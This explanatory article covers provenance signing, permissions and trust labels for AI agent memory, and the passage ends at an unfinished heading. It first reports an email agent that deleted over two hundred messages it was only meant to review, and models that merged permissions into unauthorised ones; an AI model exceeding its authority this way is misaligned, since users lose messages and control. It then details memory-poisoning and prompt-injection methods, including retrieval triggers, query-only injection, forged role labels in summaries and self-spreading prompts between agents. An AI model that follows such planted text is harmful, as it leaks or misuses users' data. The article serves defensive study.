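# Provenance signing and write permissions for the context and memory of AI agents

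## Why does an AI agent need to know who wrote what it reads?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model and other software to carry out a task over many steps. To fulfil a single request, it may search a mailbox, open a web page, update a customer record and email a summary to its user. Many parties write the text that steers this work. A developer writes the agent's standing instructions and a user gives it orders, but the agent also reads emails and web pages by strangers, output from tools and other agents, and notes it saved weeks before. In security, a principal is any party that can write or authorise something. The provenance of an item is the record of where it came from, who wrote it and which earlier items went into it.

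An office worker who finds a note asking for the client list will want to know who left it. Language models are bad at checking who wrote a text because of how they take in text. Developers who want an agent to treat a stranger's request differently from its user's therefore have to record who wrote each text outside the model, and write rules that use that record.

### The agent loop

Nearly all agents run on the same cycle, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls the agent loop. The program around the model sends it the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools, which are functions such as reading email or sending a message. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run one of those functions with particular arguments. After a tool call, the program runs the function,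 adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer.

The model can only produce a text request to send an email, and the surrounding program carries out or rejects that request. A developer can therefore add ordinary code that checks any sensitive action before it runs. A sensitive action is a tool call with real consequences, such as a payment, an email or a change of settings.

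A model's context is all the text it receives for one step. The context does not outlast the session, so agents commonly also have a memory store, which is storage outside the model that the agent writes to and reads back later. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) divides each turn of the agent's loop into four stages: retrieving relevant memories, planning, acting, and writing something back. Recent exchanges stay in a sliding window for the length of the session, while longer-lived material goes into a database that the program searches for each request.

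Agents still need a separate memory store, even though contexts have grown. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), contexts have gone from about 4,000 tokens in early GPT models to more than 200,000, but they still don't keep anything between sessions or provide a way to delete an item or control access to it. Another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), criticizes a gap in the research that is more relevant to authorship. Researchers have extensively measured whether models can read what is in a long context, but have not examined whether the agent was right to make a given item permanent.

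### One stream of tokens

Before each step, the program labels every message with a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the user's messages, "assistant" for the model's own earlier output, and "tool" for tool results. It then joins the messages into one long string, which the model receives as a sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The role labels are tokens too. So a user's order and a stranger's web page both reach the model as tokens in the same sequence.

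In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. For example, a job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it, and the model may do so. SQL injection is a similar attack on older software, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent it by sending the database its command and its data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that no such remedy exists for language models, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", with no separation between instructions and data.

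Developers train models to give the role labels weight, but the style of a text can override its label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each token. The researchers trained them on identical passages wrapped in different role labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled an entire conversation with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as user text. The classifiers still rated the passages in the style of the model's own reasoning at 85% for reasoning and 2% for user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most.

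Newer models than gpt-oss-20b may well respect the labels more, but nothing in the design forces them to, so David C advises developers to assume that a model can be confused and to limit what it can do. He repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. For example, an agent would lose access to the payment tool while reading a stranger's email. Applying this rule requires knowing whose text the model is reading.

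### The backup note

That is easy enough while the stranger's email is still in the context, but memory makes it much harder. Louck (2026) gives an example in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*. An agent researching a task opens a web page that contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address whenever backups come up. The agent saves a note about the page in its own words. Weeks later, in an unrelated session, the user asks about backups, the program retrieves the note, and the agent sends the list.

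Memory poisoning is getting hostile content into an agent's memory store so that it steers the agent later, and attackers can do this in several ways. Louck's case is hard to catch because the agent rewrites the content. The agent summarizes a web page in a note, and by the time it acts on the note, the page is no longer in its context. A filter that inspects the session will find a reasonable question from the user and a note in the agent's usual style. Ordinary summarizing has removed the evidence that the content came from an untrusted source, which Louck calls laundering.

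An agent can exceed its permissions even without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites an email agent that lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when the program compressed its context in February 2026. The agent deleted more than two hundred messages that it was only supposed to review. The researchers also had seven models, including Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.3, maintain a memory of who had permission to do what. In one case, an approver allows a buyer to order lunches from a caterer. Someone without authority to grant permissions later lists the caterer in the purchasing system under lunches and reception refreshments. The model merges the two entries into one that allows the buyer to order refreshments as well.

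When the models updated structured records piece by piece, the resulting memory contained a false permission for up to 45.4% of the requests that the agent should have refused. Two further models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, acted on such permissions in 99.0% of trials. Averaged over three business settings, the rate of unauthorised actions was 27.7% with memory built up this way and 0.8% when the model writing the memory saw the full history at once. So the models could work out who had authorised what, but they lost track of it through repeated rewriting, which agents with long memories do routinely.

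### Four questions about one note

Suppose a developer wants the program to check the backup note before the agent relies on it. The program might check four things, which people often confuse.

If an agent writes a note based on a page by a stranger, naming the agent as the note's author is correct but misleading, because the idea came from the stranger. Tracing the idea to its source requires a derivation graph, a record of which earlier items influenced each new one, that links the note to the page.

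Has it changed since? No. The note is word for word what the agent saved.

The agent was allowed to write the note, because the memory store is for saving notes and the agent has permission to use it.

One of the four questions is what the text may now cause the agent to do. In most simple agents, the answer is anything the agent can do. This is the only question whose answer could have stopped the email, and a system may answer the other three perfectly without addressing it.

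Other items fail different checks. If a disk fault garbles a genuine instruction from the user, its text is wrong even though its author is correct. If a colleague's agent writes a sensible entry into a store it should not write to, only the third check catches it. The fourth check rarely has a yes-or-no answer. For example, a stranger's article on backup practice may properly inform what the agent tells its user about backups, but it should not affect where the agent sends the customer list.

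None of the four is about whether what the agent reads is true. Saidi (2026) writes in *MutMem*, which describes a memory system that signs every change, that "A false claim can be correctly signed". An authentic record can also go out of date. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains perfectly traceable after somebody has cancelled the booking. What influenced a decision may also differ from what justified it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of record-keeping in agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. A complete derivation graph would show that the backup note led to the email, but not whether the note was a reason to send it.

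### The basic tools

Cryptography deals with the second question and part of the first. A signature is a code that a key holder computes from a text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check which key holder approved the text and whether it has changed since. If the memory service signs the backup note when saving it, a valid signature weeks later shows that the service approved exactly those words, but it shows nothing about the web page.

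A message authentication code (MAC), commonly HMAC, does a similar job with one shared secret key that is used both to make the code and to check it. A MAC suits a memory service that checks only its own notes, but any program able to check the backup note's MAC could also have forged it.

A hash chain protects a log by making changes to it detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the hash. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so if someone deletes the line recording the agent's visit to the web page, the hash in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. An intruder who can rewrite the entire log can recompute all the hashes, so somebody has to keep the latest hash elsewhere.

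Capabilities define permissions. Each capability is an unforgeable token that names an object and what its holder may do to it. An agent answering a question about backups might hold a capability to read the backup schedule but none to export the customer list, so it couldn't carry out the poisoned note's instruction to export that list.

The usual tool for the fourth question is the trust label (security papers call it an "integrity label"), which marks how far an item's sources deserve trust. The web page gets the label "untrusted". Taint is an untrusted label that passes from an item to whatever the agent derives from it, so the note inherits the page's label even though the agent wrote every word of it. Endorsement is a trusted party's deliberate decision to raise a label. In *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agent memory, the user confirms the exact text on display, and the system then makes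 a new, authorised copy of it. A user who saw the backup note at that point, including the outside address, could refuse to confirm it.

Designers tend to combine these. A memory entry in *MemLineage* (2026) carries the writer's identity, a hash of the original source, one of four trust levels, a list of the entries it descends from, and a signature covering all of these fields. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) outlines an entry that also records the capability under which the agent wrote it.

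### Where the rules come from

The labels are about fifty years old. Military computer security in the 1970s was mostly concerned with secrets getting out. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written at MITRE for the US Air Force, addressed the opposite danger, bad information getting in. Biba distinguished direct sabotage, in which an attacker overwrites a protected file, from indirect sabotage, in which the victim takes in something the attacker has prepared. He compared the indirect kind to poison hidden in food. The backup note is an example of indirect sabotage.

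Biba's best-known rule, the strict integrity policy, gives every program and every item a level. A program may read only items at its own level or above, and may change only items at its own level or below. Applied to an agent this is safe and nearly useless, since a trusted agent could never open a web page. A second version, the low-water mark, lets the program read anything, but each reading may pull it down:

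new level of the program = min(current level, level of the item read)

Biba proved that under this rule, along any chain of reading and writing, the last item can never rank higher than the first. After opening the web page, the agent could save its note only among the untrusted items, and when it recalled the note weeks later, its own rank would drop again. Paraphrasing the page would not change this, because the rule does not depend on wording. Biba called the policy's behaviour in practice "rather disagreeable", since a program that reads one bad item loses the right to change good ones until it is restarted. Costa and colleagues met the same problem in agents, where one untrusted tool result taints the rest of the conversation. Much of the work on trust labels since then has tried to avoid this problem.

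Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) supplied the general mathematics. Her model has a set of classes, a rule for which class may flow into which, and an operation that gives the class of anything made from two items. Under mild assumptions these form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound, which is the lowest class that both may flow into. Anything made from two items gets the least upper bound of their classes. Otherwise, a system could forbid copying *a* into *c* but allow *a* + *b* to go there, and anyone could copy *a* by setting *b* to zero.

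Denning's examples concern secrecy, but the scheme works equally well for trust, and the smallest useful lattice has two levels. Costa and colleagues write T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U, which means that trusted data may flow into untrusted places but never the reverse. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels.

| What the agent combines | Labels | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request and the company's backup policy | T ⊔ T | T |
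| The user's request and the stranger's web page | T ⊔ U | U |
| The web page and a stranger's email | U ⊔ U | U |

Untrusted is the top label here and the bottom label in Biba's scheme, but in both, one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. A finer lattice uses sets of possible writers as labels and combines them by union. The note's label would then be {user, web page}, which shows who may have contributed to it as well as whether to distrust it.

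Denning also distinguished explicit flows, where a value passes from one place to another, from implicit flows, where a value determines whether something happens. The backup note involves both, because the page supplied the address and the reason to send anything. Checking only where the address came from would miss an instruction on the page to mail the list to someone already in the user's contacts.

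Biba and Denning leave open who may raise a label. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson drew an answer for commercial systems from bookkeeping. Staff should change important records only through approved procedures, and a procedure that takes in outside data must either turn it into valid data or reject it, which is close to endorsement. They also required separation of duties, which guards against fraud by ensuring that the person who orders goods does not also sign for their arrival. By that standard, the agent that wrote the backup note cannot also vouch for it.

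## How does hostile text get into an agent's context and memory?

The backup note entered the agent's memory through a web page, but attackers can also write to the memory database directly, send ordinary requests to an agent that keeps one memory for all its users, or plant text in a tool's output, another agent's message or a conversation that the agent is about to summarize. A control that blocks one route may not block another. For example, a database password keeps out intruders, but it doesn't stop the agent from saving a note about a hostile web page, because the agent has the password.

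An attack through memory succeeds only if the hostile text gets into the store, whatever route it takes, the program retrieves it for a later request, and the model acts on it. Published success rates often cover only one of these steps, and the rate for the whole attack can be much lower.

### Writing to the database directly

An attacker with write access still has to make the program pick a handful of planted records over thousands of genuine ones. Memory systems usually choose records with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) exploits this with a trigger, a short phrase that appears in both the planted records and the victim's request. A search program adjusts the phrase until requests containing it have embeddings close to one another and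 far from those of ordinary requests. A request with the trigger then brings up the planted records, while other requests work almost as well as before.

They tried this on agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records, running on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They planted 20 records among about 23,000 driving memories, 4 among 10,000 encyclopedia passages and 2 among 700 health-record tasks. In 81.2% of trials, every record the agent retrieved was planted. The attack had its final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6% of trials. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches only the retrieval figure.

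This attacker needs both write access and a way to get the trigger into another person's request. Filtering the text did little to stop the attack, which still succeeded in 50% of driving trials and 62% of question-answering trials when a model reworded every request first. Access control is better suited to this route, because planted records have no effect if the database rejects writes from outsiders or the agent ignores records without a valid signature. That doesn't help if the store draws on public pages that anyone may edit, such as Wikipedia's, which Chen and colleagues give as one way to plant records.

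### Asking ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that requires only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. Such an agent saves past requests together with its reasoning, and retrieves those similar to a new request as examples to follow.

Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's prescriptions. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false claim that A's data is now under B. The agent reasons from that claim, and the program saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter versions of the claim, and the agent uses the saved examples to fill in what is missing. Eventually the store contains questions about A without the claim, paired with reasoning that still leads to B. When somebody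 else asks about A, the program retrieves those examples and the agent follows them.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA mainly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on agents for health records, web shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the malicious reasoning, and the attack then succeeded on 76.8% of later test requests. This success rate ranged from 57.0% for swapping patients to 98.9% for a GPT-4o shopping agent. Unrelated requests from other users sometimes made the attack less effective. In a smaller test of patient swaps, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of these requests rose from 25 to 100, but the shopping agent barely benefited.

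Signing the records would not help here, because the agent really did write them all. Screening requests is unreliable. GPT-4o, asked to flag anything risky, caught 123 of 135 attacks on one of the health-record databases but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests. On the shopping agent, it caught only 53 of 135 attacks. Giving each user a separate memory keeps an attacker's records out of other users' memories. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could still hijack the victim's account, but that is much harder than asking questions.

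### Documents and web pages

Keeping users' memories separate doesn't protect a user whose own agent reads a hostile file. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked DataInterpreter running on GPT-4o. This data-analysis agent reuses records of its past successes. They gave it a documentation file containing code. The agent ran the code, which built a memory store of 100 sound records and 10 poisoned ones that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, as safe. Across 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, 23 of them poisoned.

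That is a large share for a tenth of the store, but Srivastava and He measured only retrieval, not whether the agent took the shortcuts. The attack also needs an agent that runs code it finds in files. Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign each record after completing a task successfully and ignore unsigned records. This defense suits the attack because the code wrote the records directly, bypassing the agent's normal process for saving a success.

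A signature does not help if the agent saves the hostile text in the normal way. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies "sleeper memory poisoning", in which a document induces an assistant to save a false fact about its user. For instance, the assistant might record that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain outside address. This memory has no effect until the user exports a file.

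The researchers had one model write attack texts and another criticize them, then tried the best text on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. GPT-5.5, saving through its own memory tool, stored 99.8% of the false memories about preferences, beliefs and similar matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% of these and 6.5% of those meant to change what an agent does with its tools. An earlier attack, which hid the false memory in a fake user review, succeeded less than 5% of the time on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so success depends heavily on how the attack is worded.

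Storing the memory is only the start. These are the ranges across the six models tested, for false memories aimed at an agent's actions:

| Step | Later request on a related topic | Later request on an unrelated topic |
|---|---|---|
| The program retrieves the stored memory | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| The agent acts on it, once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| The whole attack succeeds, including storage | 3–66% | 0–5% |

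The abstract gives the 60–89% range, but the bottom row is more useful for estimating the danger to a real user. Most of the spread in that row comes from differences in how readily the models stored the memory.

Telling the assistant not to form memories from outside content helps, but not reliably. With an automatically refined version of that instruction, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of the false preferences and beliefs, down from 95.0%. An attack adapted to this defence raised the rate to 64.6%.

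### Tool outputs

This route overlaps with the last one because agents open many documents through tools, but here the user may never have chosen the text. For example, anyone can email an agent's user. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues built an email assistant and sent it one crafted message. The assistant read the message, and the program stored it. Later, when the user mentioned a sensitive subject such as tax or health, the assistant emailed the user's words to the attacker.

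An automated search improved each email over up to 40 rounds, and the researchers then tested it on new cases. After 100 intervening harmless sessions, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% against GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. The "85–100%" in the abstract combines the two models' highest figures. The researchers tested GPT-5 only with emails written for GPT-5-mini, and these succeeded in 0% to 70% of trials.

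Two rules each stopped nearly all of these attacks. The first prevented the program from saving to memory once a session had read the inbox, which reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 5%. The second marked memories from such sessions as tainted and blocked sending in any later session that retrieved one, which reduced the rate to 0% for every model and memory type. This result follows from the design, because retrieving the stored message always taints the session. But the proof assumes that the taint reaches everything derived from the email, and the rule also stops the assistant from answering an email it has just read unless the user intervenes.

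Hostile text can enter an agent's memory without the agent calling a memory tool, so a developer who watches for suspicious use of those tools may miss it. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning through tool results, the memory system updates itself from the record of each session after the session ends. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports that monitors looking for calls to save or recall a memory before sending caught none of 53 attacks that used neither call. Saving before sending also appeared in 66.7% of harmless runs.

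### Messages from other agents

Agents that work in teams read each other's messages, so one compromised agent can compromise the next. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes Prompt Infection, an attack text that makes each agent pass on a copy of it. It spreads faster when the agents share one message history. In decentralized networks it spreads logistically, speeding up at first and slowing as fewer uninfected agents remain. Marking each message with its origin significantly reduced the attack when combined with other defences.

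*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that false memories changed the models' later answers more often when they arrived in tool outputs or messages from other agents than when they arrived in user input. Developers therefore have reason to be at least as suspicious of another agent's messages as of a user's. A signature can show which agent sent a message, but an infected agent can still produce valid signatures.

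### The agent's own summaries

When a long conversation fills the context, the program asks a model for a summary and discards the original. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined this step in nine coding agents. Five of them first turn the conversation into plain text, marking each message with a label such as "User". They don't check whether a file or web page contains such a label. An attacker can therefore put one in front of a false approval, and the summarizing model will mistake the approval for the user's.

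In those five agents, the false approval entered the summary as the user's own words in 87% to 100% of trials. This never happened in the other four, which keep each message's role in a separate field that the attacker cannot reach. Dabirsiaghi, who works at the security company Pixee, ran most of these trials on the agents' real summarizing components with invented conversations. In conversations of realistic length, an agent then ran the attacker's commands in roughly 20% to 40% of trials. In a live test of one product, pi, the agent ran them about 50% of the time, but never in matching runs without the false line. Forging a record of a completed safety check did not work, because the transcript shows what the agent did.

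Developers can fix this flaw with ordinary code that neutralizes fake labels before joining the messages. Even when roles are kept separate, a summary can obscure who said what without any forgery, as in the laundering that Louck describes. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is among the four that resisted the forged label, but *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a Codex user's report of a summary that presented the assistant's own plan as the user's authorization, with no attacker involved.

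### Attacks on deployed assistants

Researchers have also attacked the memory features of commercial assistants. In 2024 Johann Rehberger showed how to plant spyware-like instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so that the Mac app kept leaking data. In 2025 he corrupted Gemini's memory with an injected instruction that delayed the tool call. Das and colleagues, who cite both attacks, write that most such attacks surfaced only briefly before vendors patched them. But in 2026 the security company Radware reported ZombieAgent, a set of new ChatGPT vulnerabilities that let an attacker reach all the personal data sources a user had connected.

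A vendor can patch such an attack by blocking the way the data gets out, but still leave the assistant saving memories from hostile documents. In 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested by hand, on the assistants' public websites, whether a hostile document could plant a false memory. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their own tests, so these are not rates for a typical attack. Claude in particular had resisted most of the attempts aimed at actions.

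### Checking each record before saving it

A natural defence on every route is to inspect each record before it enters the store. Gao and colleagues tested this on 1,227 cases, using a check that compares each new record with what the memory already contains. Against a single, openly harmful record, the check reduced the rate at which later answers matched the attacker's aim from 45% to 5%.

Attackers can split an attack across several records. One record might list the company's two deployment environments, another might describe the new one as faster, and a third might give the new one's address, which belongs to the attacker. Each record is plausible alone, and the check reduced the success rate of such combinations only from 52% to 23%. Other records take effect only when triggered, such as an instruction to copy the month-end report to an outside address. The check reduced the success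 rate of these from 77% to 28%.

So the check weakens these attacks, but several times as many still succeed as with direct ones. Combining it with checks at retrieval and a filter for unusual records brought the three rates down to 4%, 12% and 14%. The remaining difficulty is that the program saves a record without information about which other records it will later retrieve alongside it, or what the user will be asking for. A trust label can still limit the record's effects at retrieval, even if nothing in its wording looked wrong when it was saved.

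The table shows what each control could do if developers implemented it perfectly. In the table, a write permission protects only the memory store, so hostile text can still affect the session in which the agent reads it.

| Route | Could a signature stop it? | Could a write permission stop it? | Could a trust label stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the database | Yes, if the intruder lacks the key and the agent rejects unsigned records | Yes, if the database refuses outside writers | Only if the intruder cannot forge the label |
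| Ordinary queries in a shared store | No, the agent itself writes the records | Yes, by separating users' memories, unless the attacker hijacks an account | Yes, if it records which user each item came from and limits its effect on others |
| Documents and web pages | Only if the hostile record bypasses the agent's normal way of saving | Yes, by blocking writes after the agent reads untrusted text | Yes, if the agent's notes inherit the label |
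| Tool outputs | No, a genuine tool can return a stranger's text | Yes, by the same block on writes | Yes, if the label also restricts sensitive actions later |
| Messages from other agents | It stops impersonation, but not a genuine agent under an attacker's influence | Yes, if other agents cannot cause writes | Yes, if labels travel with the messages |
| The agent's own summaries | Not on the summary itself, though signed user messages would expose a forged approval | No, the agent has to be able to write its summaries | Yes, if the summary inherits the least trusted label among its sources |

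## What does a signature on a memory entry prove?

When the agent saves its backup note, the memory service can sign the note before storing it and check the signature when retrieving it. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) does this for a company assistant's memory, using a single secret key that belongs to the service. *MemLineage* instead gives the user, the agent and every other permitted writer a separate key, and logs everything they save.

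### Which fields the signature covers

The designer first has to decide what the signature will cover, because anyone who can edit the database can change the rest unnoticed. Sharma's service computes an HMAC over three fields:

tag = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ‖ time)

K is the secret key, and ‖ joins one field to the next. For the backup note, the content is the agent's sentence about sending the customer list, the session is the one in which the agent read the web page, and the time is when it saved the note. If an intruder later changes the address in the note, the tag no longer matches. Without K, the intruder can only guess a new tag, and each guess has about a 1 in 2^256 chance of being correct.

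The tag does not cover the embedding, the list of numbers that the search program uses to find the entry. An intruder could copy a genuine entry and its tag but attach a different embedding, so that the copy turns up for unrelated questions. Recomputing embeddings from the signed text would prevent this.

*MemLineage* signs a longer record. It includes the writer, the source's hash, the trust level and the list of parent entries, and adds an identifier, a timestamp, a random number used only once, an estimate of how much each parent influenced the entry, and a hash of the whole prompt the agent had when it wrote the entry. An investigator with a copy of the prompt could use that hash to prove what the agent was reading when it wrote the backup note. Without a copy, the hash is useless because nobody can turn it back into text.

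Because the signature covers the trust level, an intruder can't relabel the note from "untrusted" to "trusted" in the database. But if the program saved the note with the wrong label, the signature protects that label too.

### Joining the fields

A signing function takes one string of bytes, so the service has to join the fields first. If it joins them without separators, two different entries can get the same tag. For example, the entry "Payments need approval above $500" from session 0417 becomes "Payments need approval above $5000417", followed by the time. The entry "Payments need approval above $5000" from session 417, with the same time, becomes the same string. An intruder who can write to the database could insert the second entry under the first one's tag without knowing the key.

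Sharma's formula has this weakness if read literally. The weakness disappears if the service requires session numbers and times of fixed length, because session 417 would then be one digit short. Amazon made the same mistake in Signature Version 1, an early method for signing requests to its web services. According to *Security Evaluation on Amazon Web Services*, Colin Percival found that attackers could exploit the method because it put no separators between the names and values it signed.

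Saidi's MutMem avoids the problem by writing the length of the company's identifier in front of it and giving every other field a fixed width. It also starts each string with a label for its purpose, so that nobody can pass off a signature on one kind of record as a signature on another. *MemLineage* uses canonical CBOR, a binary format with rules that leave only one way to write each record. Two programs encoding the same record also get the same bytes, so a genuine signature doesn't fail just because one program put the fields in a different order.

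### One key or many

The same HMAC key makes and checks tags, so a valid tag on the backup note shows that the memory service, or another program with its key, accepted those words, but not whether they came from the user or the agent. Sharma's three fields don't identify the writer, although the company could perhaps look that up from the session.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tests a similar design and warns that an HMAC tag, unlike a public signature, can't be checked by outsiders and doesn't stop the signer from denying responsibility. If a customer disputed what they had told a company's assistant, the company's own tag would prove little, because the company could have made it at any time.

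In *MemLineage*, each principal has a key pair for Ed25519, a common signature scheme. The principal holds the private key, and the program keeps the public key in a registry. A valid signature on the backup note shows that it was signed with the agent's key, not the user's or a tool's. An outside auditor could confirm this without seeing any private key.

How much a signature proves depends on how the system uses its keys. If the host computer keeps both the user's and the agent's keys, one program can sign as either. In one *MemLineage* test, the program summarizes a vendor's document and saves the summary under the user's identity. The summary then has a valid signature from the user, even though the user didn't write it.

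### Detecting deletions

Signatures on individual entries can't reveal that an entry is missing. Suppose the store contains the user's instruction never to send the customer list outside the company. If an intruder deletes it, every remaining entry still passes its check. Leong lists this as a limitation of HMAC tags on individual records.

A Merkle log exposes such deletions. The program hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For four entries A, B, C and D:

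root = H(H(H(A) ‖ H(B)) ‖ H(H(C) ‖ H(D)))

To prove that C is in the log, the program supplies H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. A checker who has C and the root can then hash C, combine it with the supplied hashes, and compare the result with the root. Even with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. If the intruder removes B, the root changes. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft standard for public logs of website certificates, uses the same structure to prove that a later log contains everything in an earlier one. The intruder could not produce such a proof after removing B. When a permitted user deletes an entry in *MemLineage*, the program leaves the original in the log and adds a marker that identifies the entry and records the reason for the deletion.

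All this works only if somebody has kept an earlier root. *MemLineage* keeps its root on the machine that runs the agent, so an intruder who takes over that machine can replace both the log and the root. Its threat model excludes this attack. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a related objection that CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log for its cloud customers, can't settle a dispute involving Amazon because Amazon operates the log. Regularly sending the root to an outsider would help in both cases.

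The outsider should also store the number of entries. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) chains log entries with HMACs and includes the log's length in each saved checkpoint. Without the length, an intruder could cut off the newest entries and leave a shorter chain with every remaining link intact.

A log also doesn't expose a deletion until someone compares the log with the memory store. *MemLineage* checks that each memory the agent retrieves is in the log, but the deleted instruction is no longer there to retrieve, so the check doesn't detect the deletion. If an entry never reached the log, comparing the log with the store won't reveal that the entry is missing either. The system in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) addresses this for agents' actions by approving an action only after safely storing its record.

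### Checking an entry before the model reads it

Weeks later, the user asks about backups. Sharma's program searches only entries with valid tags. *MemLineage* checks each retrieved entry's signature and then its place in the log, and it drops any entry that fails either check. It looks up the trust label of each remaining entry and passes the entry to the model between markers that show the label.

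Leong tested a check of this kind on 750 bad records of five types: those with the wrong key, altered text, an expired date, a single-use number that had already been used, or no tag. The program rejected all of them. This shows that the code handles those five cases correctly, but not how well it would withstand an attacker who tries something else. Further testing found that a record dated ten minutes in the future passed the expiry check because its age came out negative. Only someone with the key could have exploited this flaw, and Leong fixed it.

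Two of these checks would need to change for long-term memory. The test expired records after 300 seconds and accepted each one only once, but an agent may need the same note several times over many months. The test program also built the model's context from the text it had submitted for checking, rather than from the record that passed. In a deployed agent, the model should receive exactly the bytes that the program verified, because otherwise an attacker might change the text after the check.

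### Keeping and replacing keys

Anyone who has the key can sign anything, so Sharma advises keeping it out of the application's code, in a secrets manager or a hardware security module (a device that computes with a key without releasing it). That protects the key from theft, but an intruder who controls a program with access to the signing service doesn't need to steal the key, because the service will sign whatever that program submits.

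Replacing keys regularly limits how long a thief can use one. Sharma suggests doing so every 30 to 90 days, or at least weekly to limit the damage if an attacker compromises the signing service. In Sharma's design, each replacement invalidates all earlier memories. The service could keep old HMAC keys to check old entries, but a thief with one of those keys could then continue forging backdated entries.

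Public-key signatures make this easier. The principal can destroy the old private key, and the program can keep the public key to check signatures. If the private key has already leaked, a log root saved at the changeover still helps, because an entry forged later will not be in the log as it stood then.

The registry of public keys needs protection too. *MemLineage* rejects a second registration of the same principal and makes a key change a separate operation, so that a partly trusted host can't quietly attach an attacker's key to an existing name. MutMem records which period's key signed each change and rejects new changes signed with a revoked key, but Saidi states that the system can't recover from a stolen key. Leong's prototype has no way to replace or revoke keys.

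Memory stores that last for many years will also need to change signature algorithms. A large enough quantum computer could forge Ed25519 signatures. Draft key-management guidance from the US standards agency NIST (Barker and Barker, 2025) now includes quantum-resistant algorithms.

Withdrawing a permission does not revoke the key that signed it. Suppose the user lets the agent share the backup schedule with a contractor, then withdraws that permission a month later. The saved permission still has a valid signature from a valid key. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) points out that such records pass provenance checks, so the program has to look up separately whether the permission still stands.

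### What signing stopped in Sharma's tests

Sharma wrote 15 questions about an invented company's policies, such as how much an employee may spend without the finance chief's approval. The store had ten genuine signed entries, and the attacker added one or three false ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions and judged the answers.

With no defence, the attacks succeeded on 14 or 15 of the 15 questions (93% to 100%). Once the program checked tags, the success rate of every attack with unsigned entries fell to 0%, and the assistant still answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly. The 0% rate would be the same for any model, because the model never sees an unsigned entry. When the false entries had valid tags, as they would if a legitimate user had written them, the attacks still succeeded 93% to 100% of the time against signing alone.

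Sharma's name for the unsigned attack, "MINJA-style", is misleading because in MINJA the agent itself saves the harmful records. Sharma also ran an attack that worked this way, and the agent signed the false entries like any others. They reached the pool of retrieved memories in all 150 trials. The attack's overall success rate still fell from 65.3% to 5.3%, but because of the other half of the system, which answers from several random samples of the memory and takes a majority vote.

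### Could a filter do the job without signatures?

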